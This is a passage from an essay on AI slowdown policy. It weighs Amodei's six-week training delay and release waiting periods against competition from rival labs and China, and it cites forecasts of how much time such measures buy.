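A company that waits alone may let others get ahead. Rodriguez argues that every week it waits, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. When OpenAI slowed down in August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

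In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI developers signed a letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing progress across the whole field, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

Rules that bind everyone would remove much of the disadvantage within the United States. Competition from China would remain, and Amodei gives it as one reason not to stop altogether. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that slowing down would reduce the American lead less than people assume, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and sometimes benefit from leaks. The article estimates that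 China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese companies would have six months' less new material to learn from.

This is a good reply to the fear that any delay gives China the lead, but it applies better to some measures than to others. ChinaTalk expects delayed releases to preserve the US lead over China and perhaps widen it. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research, a group that includes Amodei's waiting period, would shrink that lead. The argument also doesn't address Anthropic's competition with OpenAI and Google, which can keep working while Anthropic waits.

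### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of the measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Much of the progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research goes on without the new model.

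The waiting periods do considerably better in the same model:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait is also generous, because the group assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. The results suggest that a wait repeated for each new model gives more time than a single postponement, even one three times as long.

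Amodei disagrees that six weeks is trivial, calling it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says that continuing smaller research will recover only part of the lost time. He and Lifland are partly measuring different things. Anthropic may lose six weeks of its lead over OpenAI while the date when somebody builds a dangerous system hardly changes.

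LessWrong user RogerDearnaley gave another reply in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic was taking other costly steps, including moving researchers to safety. Those researchers could keep contributing long after January, and a model of when capabilities arrive doesn't account for the benefit of having better safeguards when those capabilities arrive.

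Lifland welcomes the waiting periods, partly because they will give companies practice at slowing down, but he wants longer ones. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which is longer than the American lead over China allows and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He has not said what evidence would change his mind, and stating that threshold would be at least as useful to outsiders as giving a date for the next training run.
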